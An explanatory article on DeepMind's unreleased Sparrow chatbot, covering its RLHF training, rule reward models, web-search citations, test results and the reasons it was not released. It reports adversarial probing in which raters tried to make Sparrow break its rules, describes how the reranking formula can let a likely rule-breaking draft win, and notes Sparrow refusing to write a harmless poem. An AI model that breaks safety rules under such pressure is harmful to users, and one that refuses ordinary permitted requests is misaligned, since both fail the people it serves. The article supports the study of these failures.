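# DeepMind's Sparrow, the chatbot built before ChatGPT and never released

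## DeepMind, Google and the chatbots of 2022

Sparrow was a question-answering chatbot from DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory and sister company of Google. DeepMind described it in a research paper in September 2022, ten weeks before a rival laboratory, OpenAI, opened ChatGPT to the public. In January 2023 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told TIME that the company was considering a "private beta", a trial limited to invited users, sometime that year. DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public, and Google's public chatbot, Bard, ran on a different model from a different team.

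### From language model to chatbot

A language model is a program that can write because it has been trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By 2022 every large laboratory's conversational programs were built on such models. In *In conversation with AI*, a post for DeepMind two weeks before the Sparrow announcement, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) cited OpenAI's InstructGPT, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's LaMDA as examples.

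The program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the developers compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An automatic procedure then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Chinchilla, the DeepMind language model from which Sparrow was made, has 70 billion parameters. To write, the program picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

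This procedure does not reward truth or good manners, and it penalises a false sentence that resembles the training text no more than a true one. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the post that introduced Sparrow, listed the resulting problems: chatbots built on language models can give invented information, use discriminatory language or encourage unsafe behaviour.

After this training alone, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. The easiest way to turn it into a chatbot is to put a sample conversation between a user and a polite, knowledgeable assistant before whatever the real user types. The most likely continuation is then another polite, knowledgeable reply. The software cuts the text off where the user's next turn would begin, waits for the real user to type, and feeds the whole conversation back into the model to generate the next reply.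 DeepMind prompted Chinchilla this way, without further training, and used it as a baseline for comparison with Sparrow.

Developers can also train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Google fine-tuned LaMDA on replies that people had rated for whether they were sensible, interesting and safe.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplements examples of good replies with people's preferences, because people find it hard to define a good conversation but fairly easy to say which of two replies they prefer. DeepMind showed participants several answers to the same question and asked which they liked most. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a conversation and an answer and returns a score. In the usual form of the method, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted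 chance that a person will prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepMind had become known for using reinforcement learning in games. Its early program for the computer game Breakout played millions of rounds and received a reward whenever it scored. In RLHF, the reward model's scores replace the game's points.

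A reward model is less reliable than a game's exact score because it only estimates how people would judge an answer. A chatbot trained too hard to maximise that estimate can produce answers that score well but read badly, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. People's judgements can also be wrong, and DeepMind acknowledged that even experts have difficulty checking a chatbot's answers for correctness. For Sparrow, the company added web search so that raters could see evidence, and a separate reward model to detect breaches of its rules.

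OpenAI also trained ChatGPT with RLHF. The method was publicly known in 2022, and the laboratories differed much more in who could use their chatbots than in how they trained them.

### A separate company under Alphabet

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in early 2014. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, put the price at £400 million ($658 million) in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*; TIME reports about $500 million. Hassabis turned down a larger offer from Facebook, and says he did so partly because Google accepted DeepMind's ethical red lines as a condition of the sale. The deal also gave DeepMind money and computing power. Mallaby estimates that Google eventually spent nearly a billion dollars a year on DeepMind's research in London.

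In 2015 Google became a subsidiary of a new holding company, Alphabet, and DeepMind became a separate company under Alphabet instead of a part of Google. Google also had its own AI research team, Google Brain. Patel described this arrangement in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, a 2023 interview with Hassabis for the technology site The Verge. In 2022 each of these two large laboratories had its own chatbot, LaMDA from Google Brain and Sparrow from DeepMind.

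For years, DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Alphabet for an independent legal structure that would have kept any single corporation from controlling DeepMind's AI. Alphabet ended the talks in 2021.

On Google's side, it is fairly clear that senior executives could decide to release a chatbot, and they repeatedly declined. The Google Brain team wanted to give the public limited access to Meena, the chatbot of January 2020 that later became LaMDA, but executives refused because they said it fell short of Google's principles on safety and fairness. The team then asked to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, the company's voice helper, and to open a public demonstration. Executives refused both requests, and the two lead researchers, Daniel de Freitas and Noam Shazeer, eventually left. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine caused controversy by claiming that LaMDA was sentient, which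 most scientists rejected. After the internal row that followed, executives dropped a public release they had been considering.

DeepMind had an ethics board, the Institutional Review Committee, chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, with members from all parts of the company. Ibrahim told TIME that DeepMind's own executives made the final decision when there were disagreements. Hassabis said the board had discussed whether to publish the research behind Chinchilla, since it showed others how to get more capability from the same computing power. By these accounts, DeepMind had its own procedure for deciding what to release, but neither DeepMind nor Alphabet has disclosed what legal power DeepMind had to resist its parent. When TIME asked what would happen if the two leaderships disagreed, Ibrahim said only that the issue had not come up.

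Thibault Sottiaux, who spent six years at DeepMind and now leads engineering for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has described a much tighter limit. IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays his post on X saying that Google had a rule against DeepMind releasing products that might disrupt Google's existing business. This is one person's recollection, made nearly four years after ChatGPT while he was working for a competitor, and no document has emerged to support it. It does fit what DeepMind is known to have released. In the summer of 2022 the company was giving away AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which threatened no Google product. A chatbot that answers factual questions is much closer to Google Search. On the other hand, Hassabis told a magazine in January 2023 that DeepMind itself was considering a private beta, which would be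 odd if a standing rule forbade it. But ChatGPT had changed Google's position by then, and any such rule may have lapsed.

### The chatbots that came before ChatGPT

ChatGPT was neither the first capable chatbot nor the first that outsiders could try. At least five others existed by the autumn of 2022.

| Chatbot | Developer | Who could use it before ChatGPT came out |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google (Google Brain) | Google employees; from August 2022 also people in the United States who signed up for AI Test Kitchen, an app with a few limited demonstrations |
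| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Adults in the United States, through a public website, from August 2022 |
| An assistant, later named Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff and the people it paid to test and rate answers |
| LMChat | DeepMind | Nobody outside the company |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | Participants in DeepMind's own studies |

Only Meta had put a chatbot on an open website, and only in one country. Google limited access to its chatbot through a sign-up list, and the other companies kept theirs internal. A book review of *The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong describes this caution about releasing new models as close to a shared policy among AI companies. According to the review, the policy broke down when OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product.

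Later accounts often confuse the two Google-owned laboratories, and the names LaMDA, Sparrow and LMChat are easy to mix up. Google built LaMDA, which had 137 billion parameters and later powered the first version of Bard. DeepMind developed Sparrow from the smaller Chinchilla and published a paper on it with test results. LMChat was also DeepMind's, but the public knows of it mainly through Sottiaux, who dates it to a year before ChatGPT. That would make it about ten months older than the Sparrow paper. IT之家 adds that LMChat later received another internal code name, which it does not give. LMChat may have become Sparrow, but Sottiaux's account as reported does not connect them, so Sottiaux's recollections of the shelving of LMChat are weak evidence about Sparrow.

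DeepMind called Sparrow a "research model and proof of concept" in its announcement, and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at the company, told VentureBeat that it was not ready for deployment.

### From the Sparrow paper to the merger

The main events fall within about seven months.

- **22 September 2022.** DeepMind announces Sparrow and publishes the research paper.
- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, free of charge, to anyone who opens an account in a country where it operates.
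- **12 January 2023.** TIME publishes its interview with Hassabis, including the remark about a private beta.
- **6 February 2023.** Google announces Bard, built on LaMDA. Early access begins on 21 March.
- **April 2023.** Alphabet merges DeepMind and Google Brain into a single unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive.

Before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind had not felt much threatened by OpenAI. Mallaby, who visited Hassabis just as ChatGPT was spreading, told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that the mood changed at once and that Hassabis spoke of war. Fortune (2023) cited an internal memo, first reported by CNBC, in which Google asked one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. Google would not yet confirm that a public chatbot was coming, but it announced Bard within a week.

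A later report overstated DeepMind's plans for Sparrow. Hassabis had told TIME that DeepMind was considering a private beta. By early March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) had turned this into a statement that Sparrow would be released more widely during the year. Anyone who read only the Axios article would think DeepMind had broken a promise, but Hassabis had not promised a release. The merger followed in April, after which DeepMind was no longer a separate company with its own chatbot to launch.

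Hassabis led the merged laboratory for a little over three years. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, their messages to staff that day, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the move would free Hassabis from daily management for larger questions about advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, placed it in the context of delayed models and a string of prominent departures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

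## How Sparrow was trained and how it did in tests

DeepMind trained Sparrow to answer factual questions and follow-ups rather than make open-ended small talk, because people can judge fairly easily whether an answer gave them the information they wanted. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes the training as a cycle. Raters judged the current version's replies, and the researchers used those judgements to train reward models and a better version. Raters then judged that version.

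### Collecting the judgements

The cycle began with the prompted baseline, whose sample conversation the researchers wrote by hand. In it, a "respectful, polite and inclusive" assistant says when the French Revolution took place, declines to compare two presidents and tells a user with a tingling leg to ask a doctor.

Raters did two kinds of work. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation with several possible next replies, most often four, and picked the best. The chosen reply then became part of the conversation. The model also wrote the user's lines, and raters picked the best of those in the same way. This produced about 50,000 comparisons, to which the researchers added 23,000 from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quotations from the web.

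The second kind of work was adversarial probing, in which each rater saw one rule, tried to steer the model into breaking it, and then marked on a five-point scale whether it had. The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations. Some of the 23 rules concern harm ("Do not make statements which are threatening"), and others concern false claims about the program itself, such as having a body or a life history. A few require relevant replies without repetition. Because the baseline seldom produced harmful language unless provoked, the researchers took most of the harm rules from published research on harmful language. They also consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about medical, legal and financial advice.

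### Two reward models and reinforcement learning

The preference reward model scores a reply by how much raters would like it. Every comparison in its training data included a reply taken from another conversation, which taught the model to give off-topic replies low scores. The researchers also trained it to predict whether raters would find a cited answer supported and plausible.

The rule reward model receives a conversation, the text of one rule and a yes-or-no question about whether Sparrow followed that rule, and estimates the probability that it did. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all 23 rules. The researchers made both reward models from Chinchilla by adjusting only the top 16 of its 80 layers, so that the models could share the other 64 and fit in memory together.

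Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on replies that raters had preferred and on probing conversations in which it had kept the rules. Reinforcement learning then trained Sparrow one turn at a time by having it write the next turn of an unfinished conversation from a pool. The pool's starting material was questions from a Reddit forum, earlier conversations with raters, and hostile questions that Chinchilla had generated. If a turn scored well enough, the longer conversation went back into the pool, up to a limit of 12 turns. Sparrow also wrote the user's turns, so it could practise whole conversations without a person.

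For a turn in which Sparrow spoke as the assistant, the reward was:

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and faulty formatting

The researchers rescaled the preference and rule scores to a common range and added the usual penalty for drift. They then left parts out to test what each contributed. Training on preferences alone made replies much more popular with raters but increased rule-breaking. Adding either the rule scores or hostile conversations to the training reduced rule-breaking, and adding both reduced it most.

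### Searching Google and choosing among eight drafts

To search the web, Sparrow writes a query as a turn in the conversation. Separate software sends the query to Google, converts a result to plain text and extracts a passage of up to 500 characters around the snippet that Google returned. The software adds this passage to the conversation, where Sparrow can draw on it to write its answer. The user sees the same passage beside the answer and can compare the two.

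Sparrow could draw on only one passage for each answer, while WebGPT, an earlier research system from OpenAI, could scroll through pages and follow links. Sparrow had to fit its instructions, the whole conversation and the search results into 2,048 tokens, which left little room for more passages.

The full system used reranking. For every reply, Sparrow wrote four drafts without searching. It also wrote two search queries, took two results from each and wrote one draft from each result, which made eight drafts in all. The reward models scored them with this formula, and the user saw the winner:

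score = e^*p* / (e^*p* + e^*m*) × (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *p* is the draft's preference score and *m* is the average preference score on examples held back from training. The first factor estimates the chance that a rater would prefer this draft to an average reply. Each *r* is the estimated probability that the draft follows one of the *n* rules, and the second factor is the geometric mean of those probabilities.

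In an invented example, there are two rules and the average preference score is 0. Draft A has a preference score of 2 and rule scores of 0.9 and 0.4. Its first factor is 0.88 and its second is 0.60, which multiply to about 0.53. Draft B has a preference score of only 1, but both its rule scores are 0.95. Its factors are 0.73 and 0.95, which multiply to about 0.69, so the user sees draft B.

A long list of rules weakens this protection. Suppose the formula covers all 23 rules, and draft A scores 0.95 on 22 of them and 0.4 on the last. The geometric mean is about 0.91, which raises draft A's total to 0.81, and it beats draft B. Draft B would win only if draft A's score on the last rule fell to about 0.01. The formula reliably blocks a draft that the rule model rates as almost certain to break a rule, but an appealing draft can still win if the model gives it a moderate chance of breaking one.

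Reranking also determined whether Sparrow cited anything, because drafts written with and without a search were scored against each other. Its drawback is that the system has to write and score eight drafts for every reply. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds none to each reply afterwards.

### Results

For the main comparison, raters saw Sparrow's reply next to two from the prompted baseline, one written with a search and one without. The conversations started from 200 questions, half from the Reddit set and half from earlier conversations with raters. Of the versions the researchers tried, the one with both reinforcement learning and eight-draft reranking did best on preference and rule-following combined. Raters agreed on which of the three replies was best 67% of the time.

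When raters tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The paper charts the baseline's rate without printing the number. DeepMind put it at roughly three times Sparrow's rate, or about 24%, while *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives 20%. On either figure, training cut violations by more than half. The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the general rule against harm and the four on helpfulness.

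Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's cited answers to be supported and plausible. The size of the improvement depends on which version is used for comparison.

| Version | Factual turns with a citation | Cited answers rated supported and plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted baseline, always searching | 100% | 61% |
| Prompted baseline, choosing when to search | 70% | 70% |
| Prompted baseline with eight-draft reranking | 88% | 71% |
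| Fine-tuned model with eight-draft reranking | 91% | 76% |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning and eight-draft reranking) | 84% | 78% |

The gain was 17 points over the baseline that always searched, but only 7 over the reranked baseline. Reinforcement learning added 2 points to the result from fine-tuning and reranking, a difference within the margin of error.

In its announcement, DeepMind also overstated what the 78% meant, describing it as how often Sparrow gave a plausible, supported answer to factual questions. The figure leaves out the 16% of factual turns on which Sparrow cited nothing. Counting those, about 66% of factual turns got a cited answer that passed. Some of the omissions were reasonable, though, since in about half of the cases where raters had wanted a citation and Sparrow gave none, they agreed after reading the reply that one would not have been useful.

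Sparrow's answers could be false even when the evidence it cited supported them. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, Sparrow said they burn the houses down, and cited a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. It also said that *A Midsummer Night's Dream* had been staged 118 times, but that figure was a count within a sample of 1,000 productions. Hassabis told TIME four months later that citing sources still needed work.

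Glaese and colleagues checked Sparrow's factual accuracy in a small test. Raters held 100 ordinary question-and-answer conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted baseline, and some of the paper's authors then checked the factual claims against outside sources. They rated 82% of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, against 63% for the baseline. Counting only replies rated true, the figures were 63% and 44%. These results are encouraging but weak evidence for the training method. The people checking the answers had helped to build the system, and the baseline in this test could not search, so web access alone may explain much of the difference. The authors add that it would not be hard for someone to make Sparrow say something false if they tried.

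The strongest support for the method comes from a test comparing specific rules with a general one. Raters tried to make the prompted baseline break a rule in 1,078 conversations, targeting one specific rule in half of them and a general rule against harmful statements in the other half. Other raters then judged all the conversations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific harm rule but only 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. Specific rules also improved automatic detection, since a rule model trained on half of the data did better than a general safety classifier trained on all of it.

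The general rule was still useful for finding harms that the specific rules missed. In 566 conversations that targeted the general rule, the researchers found at least 19 with such harms. Five of these contained advice on killing or poisoning people, and three contained advice on suicide.

### Where the training failed

Training did not improve how well Sparrow followed five of its rules, which banned stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions (subtle slights against marginalised groups) and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest three causes. Sparrow often found convincing web pages that supported a forbidden answer. When a rater asked how to sue someone over a slap, for example, it passed on legal advice from a law website. The researchers had also collected less data on upsetting topics to protect the raters. Finally, many of the people choosing the best reply had never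 worked on the rules and may have chosen replies that broke them.

The shortage of data can only partly explain the failures. The researchers had more than 1,000 ratings each for medical and legal advice, but only 517 for threats and 284 for sexual aggression, and neither of those last two rules is on the list of failures. For medical and legal advice, the search results seem the likelier cause, because they made Sparrow's answers easier to check but also supplied material it was not supposed to use.

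Training made one problem worse. The researchers tested for social bias with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and the only correct answer is "I don't know". On these, the bias score is:

bias = error rate × (2 × share of stereotyped answers among the guesses − 1)

A score of 0 means no bias, and positive scores mean that the model's guesses favour stereotypes. The average rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Most of the rise came from extra guessing, as the model's error rate on ambiguous questions went from 13% to 35%. Dividing each bias score by the matching error rate gives roughly 0.38 before training and 0.29 after, so the guesses themselves had apparently not become more stereotyped.

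Raters could hardly have caught this bias, because they judged one conversation at a time and it shows only across many answers. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers put five worked examples before each question. Without them, the prompted baseline declined to answer any of the questions.

Sparrow also lost some abilities outside its task. It refused to write a short rhyming poem about AI, replying that it was not human and not creative. But the researchers found no significant loss on standard tests of knowledge.

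### What the tests could not measure

The 8% figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would have seen Sparrow break a rule, because the raters were trying to cause violations. The rate in normal use would probably have been much lower. But each rater worked alone on an assigned rule, while users of a public chatbot can keep trying for days and share what works.

The raters were also a narrow group. All lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree, and 81% were white. Their questions and their sense of what counts as an insult may differ from those of people worldwide, and DeepMind acknowledged that getting similar results in other languages and cultures would take more work.

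Even a representative group of raters would miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing the problem, but a million conversations would produce about ten cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. The method estimates the small probability that each test question will produce a bad answer, then extrapolates from the riskiest questions to a much larger set. When it used 900 questions to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. DeepMind did not have this method in 2022, and it works only if the test questions resemble the ones the public will ask.

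Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind chose the rules to try out the method, not for use in a public product. They did not try to write a complete list, and said the rules "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage".

### How ChatGPT's training compared

ChatGPT's training followed much the same sequence. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned a model from its GPT-3.5 series on them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. Jacob Menick, who is thanked in the Sparrow paper for work on question answering with evidence, is also credited in OpenAI's launch post.

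Sparrow differed from ChatGPT mainly in its rules and its search. OpenAI did not describe a separate model for checking named rules, and it relied partly on an external filter to warn about or block unsafe content. ChatGPT also launched without web search. OpenAI listed the lack of a "source of truth" during reinforcement learning as one reason ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. Sparrow partly addressed this problem by quoting passages that raters could check an answer against, although a passage could itself be wrong or irrelevant. OpenAI's launch post contained no figures on accuracy or rule-breaking, so the published results don't show which chatbot was more reliable.

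OpenAI soon used rules in a similar way. For GPT-4, it added a reward from a classifier, GPT-4 itself, that checked replies against a written list of criteria. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites the Sparrow paper as related work. Mu, Helyar and colleagues developed the approach further at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), which names Sparrow as the most closely related earlier work. DeepMind had used more than 14,000 conversations labelled by people to train its rule model, whereas Mu and colleagues had a language model do the grading and labelled only 518 replies by hand to tune its instructions.

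## Why DeepMind did not release Sparrow

Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's developers, said DeepMind kept it private because it still had too many flaws. Hassabis later said it was right to be cautious. The better-known accounts, in which Google held back a chatbot because it feared bad publicity or damage to its search business, come from people talking about LaMDA or LMChat. They help explain why Sparrow was not released only if the same concerns influenced DeepMind's decision.

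### What DeepMind said in September 2022

DeepMind's post announcing Sparrow did not mention a release, and it closed by inviting research scientists to join the company's Scalable Alignment team. DeepMind admitted that Sparrow still made up facts and sometimes strayed off topic. It said that a better set of rules would need advice from policymakers, social scientists, ethicists, users and affected groups.

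In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving said DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because the chatbot had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He would not yet say whether it might suit a general assistant such as Alexa or a more specialised business product: "We're not close to there." A later version would need many more rules, probably with a few general ones at the top and detailed guidance on particular cases below them. It would also have to give consistent answers in different languages, and DeepMind's researchers could no longer choose the rules by themselves.

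This explanation is fairly convincing. Irving gave it two months before ChatGPT came out, so he had no missed opportunity to excuse. It also matches the published results, in which training failed to improve compliance with several rules and made one measure of bias worse. But Irving worked for DeepMind, and he could hardly have told a reporter about a commercial restriction if there was one. The flaws also don't explain why DeepMind gave outsiders no access, since Google had opened a few limited LaMDA demonstrations the month before even though LaMDA had flaws too.

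DeepMind may have kept Sparrow private partly because the team did not need public users. Irving described conversation with people as a long-term tool for making AI safer, and DeepMind hoped that such conversations would eventually help people judge AI systems too complex for them to understand unaided. Paid participants were enough for that research. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind advances AI safety with new Sparrow chatbot* (2022) also presented Sparrow as a step towards safer machine learning. Nothing that DeepMind or Irving said that September suggests that the team had a finished product and somebody blocked its release.

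### Hassabis's remarks in early 2023

The success of ChatGPT made a release more likely. In TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (12 January 2023), Hassabis said DeepMind was "considering" releasing Sparrow in a "private beta" that year. In the magazine's paraphrase, the delay was to let DeepMind use reinforcement learning to develop features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. It quoted Hassabis as saying, "It's right to be cautious on that front."

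Sparrow could already cite sources, so DeepMind cannot have been waiting to add that ability. DeepMind's announcement included a conversation from 9 September 2022 in which Sparrow quoted web pages to support its answers about the International Space Station. DeepMind may have been waiting to make the citations more reliable, since raters had found only 78% of the cited answers plausible and supported by their sources.

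The Independent's *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* drew on the same interview but said Sparrow could already cite sources. This is closer to the research paper, but it presents citation as an advantage of Sparrow rather than a reason for delaying its release.

Hassabis also asked the rest of the industry to slow down in the TIME interview, saying, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." That position would have been hard to defend if DeepMind had rushed out its own chatbot.

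Hassabis said more about errors in an interview with the Swiss newspaper NZZ in Davos that month. Fulterer (2023), in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, reported his view that wrong answers do not matter much in a chatbot meant to entertain but do matter in one that gives medical advice. He added that nobody can fully test a system that learns, so an error rate of zero would be very difficult to reach. He gave no date for when people could try the new chatbot, saying that the company was still considering what it had to be able to do before it went public, and might start with a beta version.

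It is unclear whether this beta would still have been Sparrow. Hassabis did not use the name in the published extract, and Fulterer described the product as the competitor to ChatGPT that DeepMind was now expected to deliver for Google. Hassabis was not yet allowed to speak openly about it, but he indicated that it would draw on Google's huge database of organised knowledge and could quote sources. The interview appeared on 6 February, the day Google announced Bard.

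In early March, Axios reported that Sparrow "will be released more widely sometime this year." This overstated the plan and implied that some outsiders were already using the chatbot, which Hassabis had not said. The article also said DeepMind was developing Sparrow to cite its references, as if it could not do so yet.

In that article Hassabis also responded to suspicion that Google had held its chatbots back to protect its search engine. He accepted that a company has to respond to "the current dynamics", but denied that fear was the issue, saying "it's about being responsible." He thought developers could put protections in place before a release instead of repairing the damage afterwards. His denial was about Google's AI tools in general, not Sparrow specifically. He was running an Alphabet company, and Google had announced Bard a month earlier, so admitting that it had protected its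 search revenue would have been damaging. Concern about safety also doesn't rule out concern about revenue.

The interviews also suggest a simpler explanation, that Hassabis did not expect people to want a chatbot so much. He told Fulterer that the public's reaction to ChatGPT had surprised him. He also said his "research soul" was a little disappointed that the best results came from the brute force of more computing power and data. To Axios he called the chatbots and image generators of the time "somewhat toy demonstrations" that still lacked planning, reasoning and memory. According to a passage from Mallaby's biography quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis and his colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence. People who thought this way had little reason to rush out a chatbot, even without worries about safety or search. This is an inference,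 since no one at DeepMind has given it as the reason for holding Sparrow back.

### What insiders said about LaMDA and LMChat

Several people who worked at Google or DeepMind have explained why the companies did not release other chatbots. They all spoke after ChatGPT had become a success, and each had some interest in how the story was told.

| Witness | Chatbot described | Reason given | Witness's interest |
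|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research | An internal Google chatbot, probably LaMDA or its forerunner Meena | Wrong answers and safety problems | Was a senior leader when Google held it back |
| Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | Google's chatbot technology in general | Risk to Google's reputation | Had to defend the company's caution to its staff |
| Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager | LaMDA | Fear of bad publicity | Had helped to build the product that Google held back |
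| Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind co-founder who later moved to Google | LaMDA | Doubts about safety and accuracy, and danger to search | Now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor |
| Thibault Sottiaux, former DeepMind engineer | LMChat | Competition with Google Search | Now works at OpenAI, a competitor |

Dean's account is closest to what DeepMind said about Sparrow. According to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026), he said the chatbot did not always get things right from a search perspective and had some safety issues. In IT之家's slightly different version, people inside Google thought the chatbot was no better than Google Search.

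The difference matters because a chatbot can be useful without being a better search engine. People also used ChatGPT to draft letters and write code, and a comparison with Search would have missed the value of those uses. Sparrow would have been easier to judge by Dean's standard, since DeepMind had trained it mainly to answer factual questions. But Dean was describing a Google chatbot from the years when DeepMind was a separate company. He left Google in August 2026, and Hassabis took over as chief scientist (Montti, 2026, *Google Chief Scientist Who Helped Build Modern Search And AI Steps Away*). Dean had made a version of the remark before he left, so he did not make it only because he was no longer at Google.

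Pichai and Dean had made a related argument to Google's staff in December 2022. According to the encyclopedia site EncycloReader, they said Google had similar capabilities to ChatGPT, but that moving too quickly was a major "reputational risk" because Google was so much larger than OpenAI. By this reasoning, a wrong answer does more harm to a company that billions of people rely on for facts than the same answer does to a start-up. In public, Google mentioned only the quality of the technology. Its spokesperson Lily Lin told Fortune in February 2023 that the company was still testing its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe".

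Nemade put much more weight on publicity. In an October 2023 interview in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, he told Kantrowitz that public relations was always "top of mind for leaders". They remembered Tay, a chatbot with a teenage persona that Microsoft released in 2016 and that was posting Nazi slogans within a day. Nemade thought OpenAI cared little about such embarrassment and was willing to release a product and then improve it with its users. He was convinced that Google would have continued to hold back LaMDA if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

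Executives at DeepMind could have had the same worry. Sparrow had rules against the kind of behaviour that had made Tay notorious, but training had not made it better at following the rules against insults and stereotypes. A hostile user could probably have obtained an embarrassing screenshot within hours of a public launch. However, Nemade was speaking only about LaMDA, and no one on the Sparrow team has given a comparable account.

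In the podcast interview described in ITPro's *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'*, Suleyman said that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" about LaMDA, who argued that it would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine search. The other half saw it as the future of search. He complained that the sceptics "just couldn't get their heads around it". This is the account people usually cite for the claim that Google was protecting its search business, but the threat to search was one of several objections that Suleyman attributed to colleagues he disagreed with, and he did not say that it decided the matter.

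He had also left Google by the autumn of 2022, when DeepMind announced Sparrow. ITPro describes him as still working there when ChatGPT launched, but the same article says he started his next company, Inflection AI, several months earlier. He can speak firsthand about the earlier arguments over LaMDA, which he wanted to release, but not about what happened at DeepMind that autumn.

Sottiaux is the only one of these witnesses who described a chatbot built at DeepMind. In the post that IT之家 reported on 2 August 2026, he claimed that the company shelved LMChat because it might compete with Google Search. He also claimed that a general rule barred DeepMind from releasing anything that could disrupt Google's existing business.

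The second claim matters more for Sparrow, because a general rule would have covered it whether or not it was the same system as LMChat. The story about search explains only what happened to LMChat. Sottiaux worked at DeepMind on AI infrastructure and machine-learning engineering, so he may have heard of such a rule without helping to make or apply it. IT之家 does not report how he learned of it.

Irving and Sottiaux could both be right. Sparrow's flaws were reason enough not to release it in September 2022, and such a rule would explain why DeepMind did not rush to turn it into a product.

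None of these people mentioned cost. Sparrow wrote eight drafts of each reply, which was manageable in a study but would have been expensive with millions of users. DeepMind could have dropped the extra drafts with some loss of quality, so cost alone would not have prevented a small trial.

### Whether LMChat was an early Sparrow

No known source shows that LMChat and Sparrow were the same system. They may be connected, since DeepMind built both within about a year of each other and LMChat later got a different code name. A laboratory of DeepMind's size could easily have developed one chatbot in stages and renamed the version it published.

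The dates neither confirm this nor rule it out. Sottiaux dates LMChat to late 2021, and DeepMind published its work on Chinchilla, the model Sparrow was built on, in early 2022. The first LMChat may have run on an older DeepMind model such as Gopher, but the team could have replaced the model and kept the rest of the project.

A better argument against the connection is that Sottiaux apparently did not mention Sparrow, at least in IT之家's account. If LMChat had become Sparrow, he could have cited DeepMind's published paper on it, which would have been much stronger evidence than his memory. He also described LMChat as a product similar to ChatGPT, whereas DeepMind presented Sparrow as a research model for answering factual questions. These are small points, and a former colleague or an internal document could overturn them.

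Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, might explain why DeepMind did not release Sparrow, since Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length. Two detailed reviews, the *Book review* on LessWrong and The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man*, discuss how ChatGPT upset DeepMind but don't mention LMChat or Sparrow. This is only weak evidence that the book omits them too, because reviewers leave out most of a long biography.

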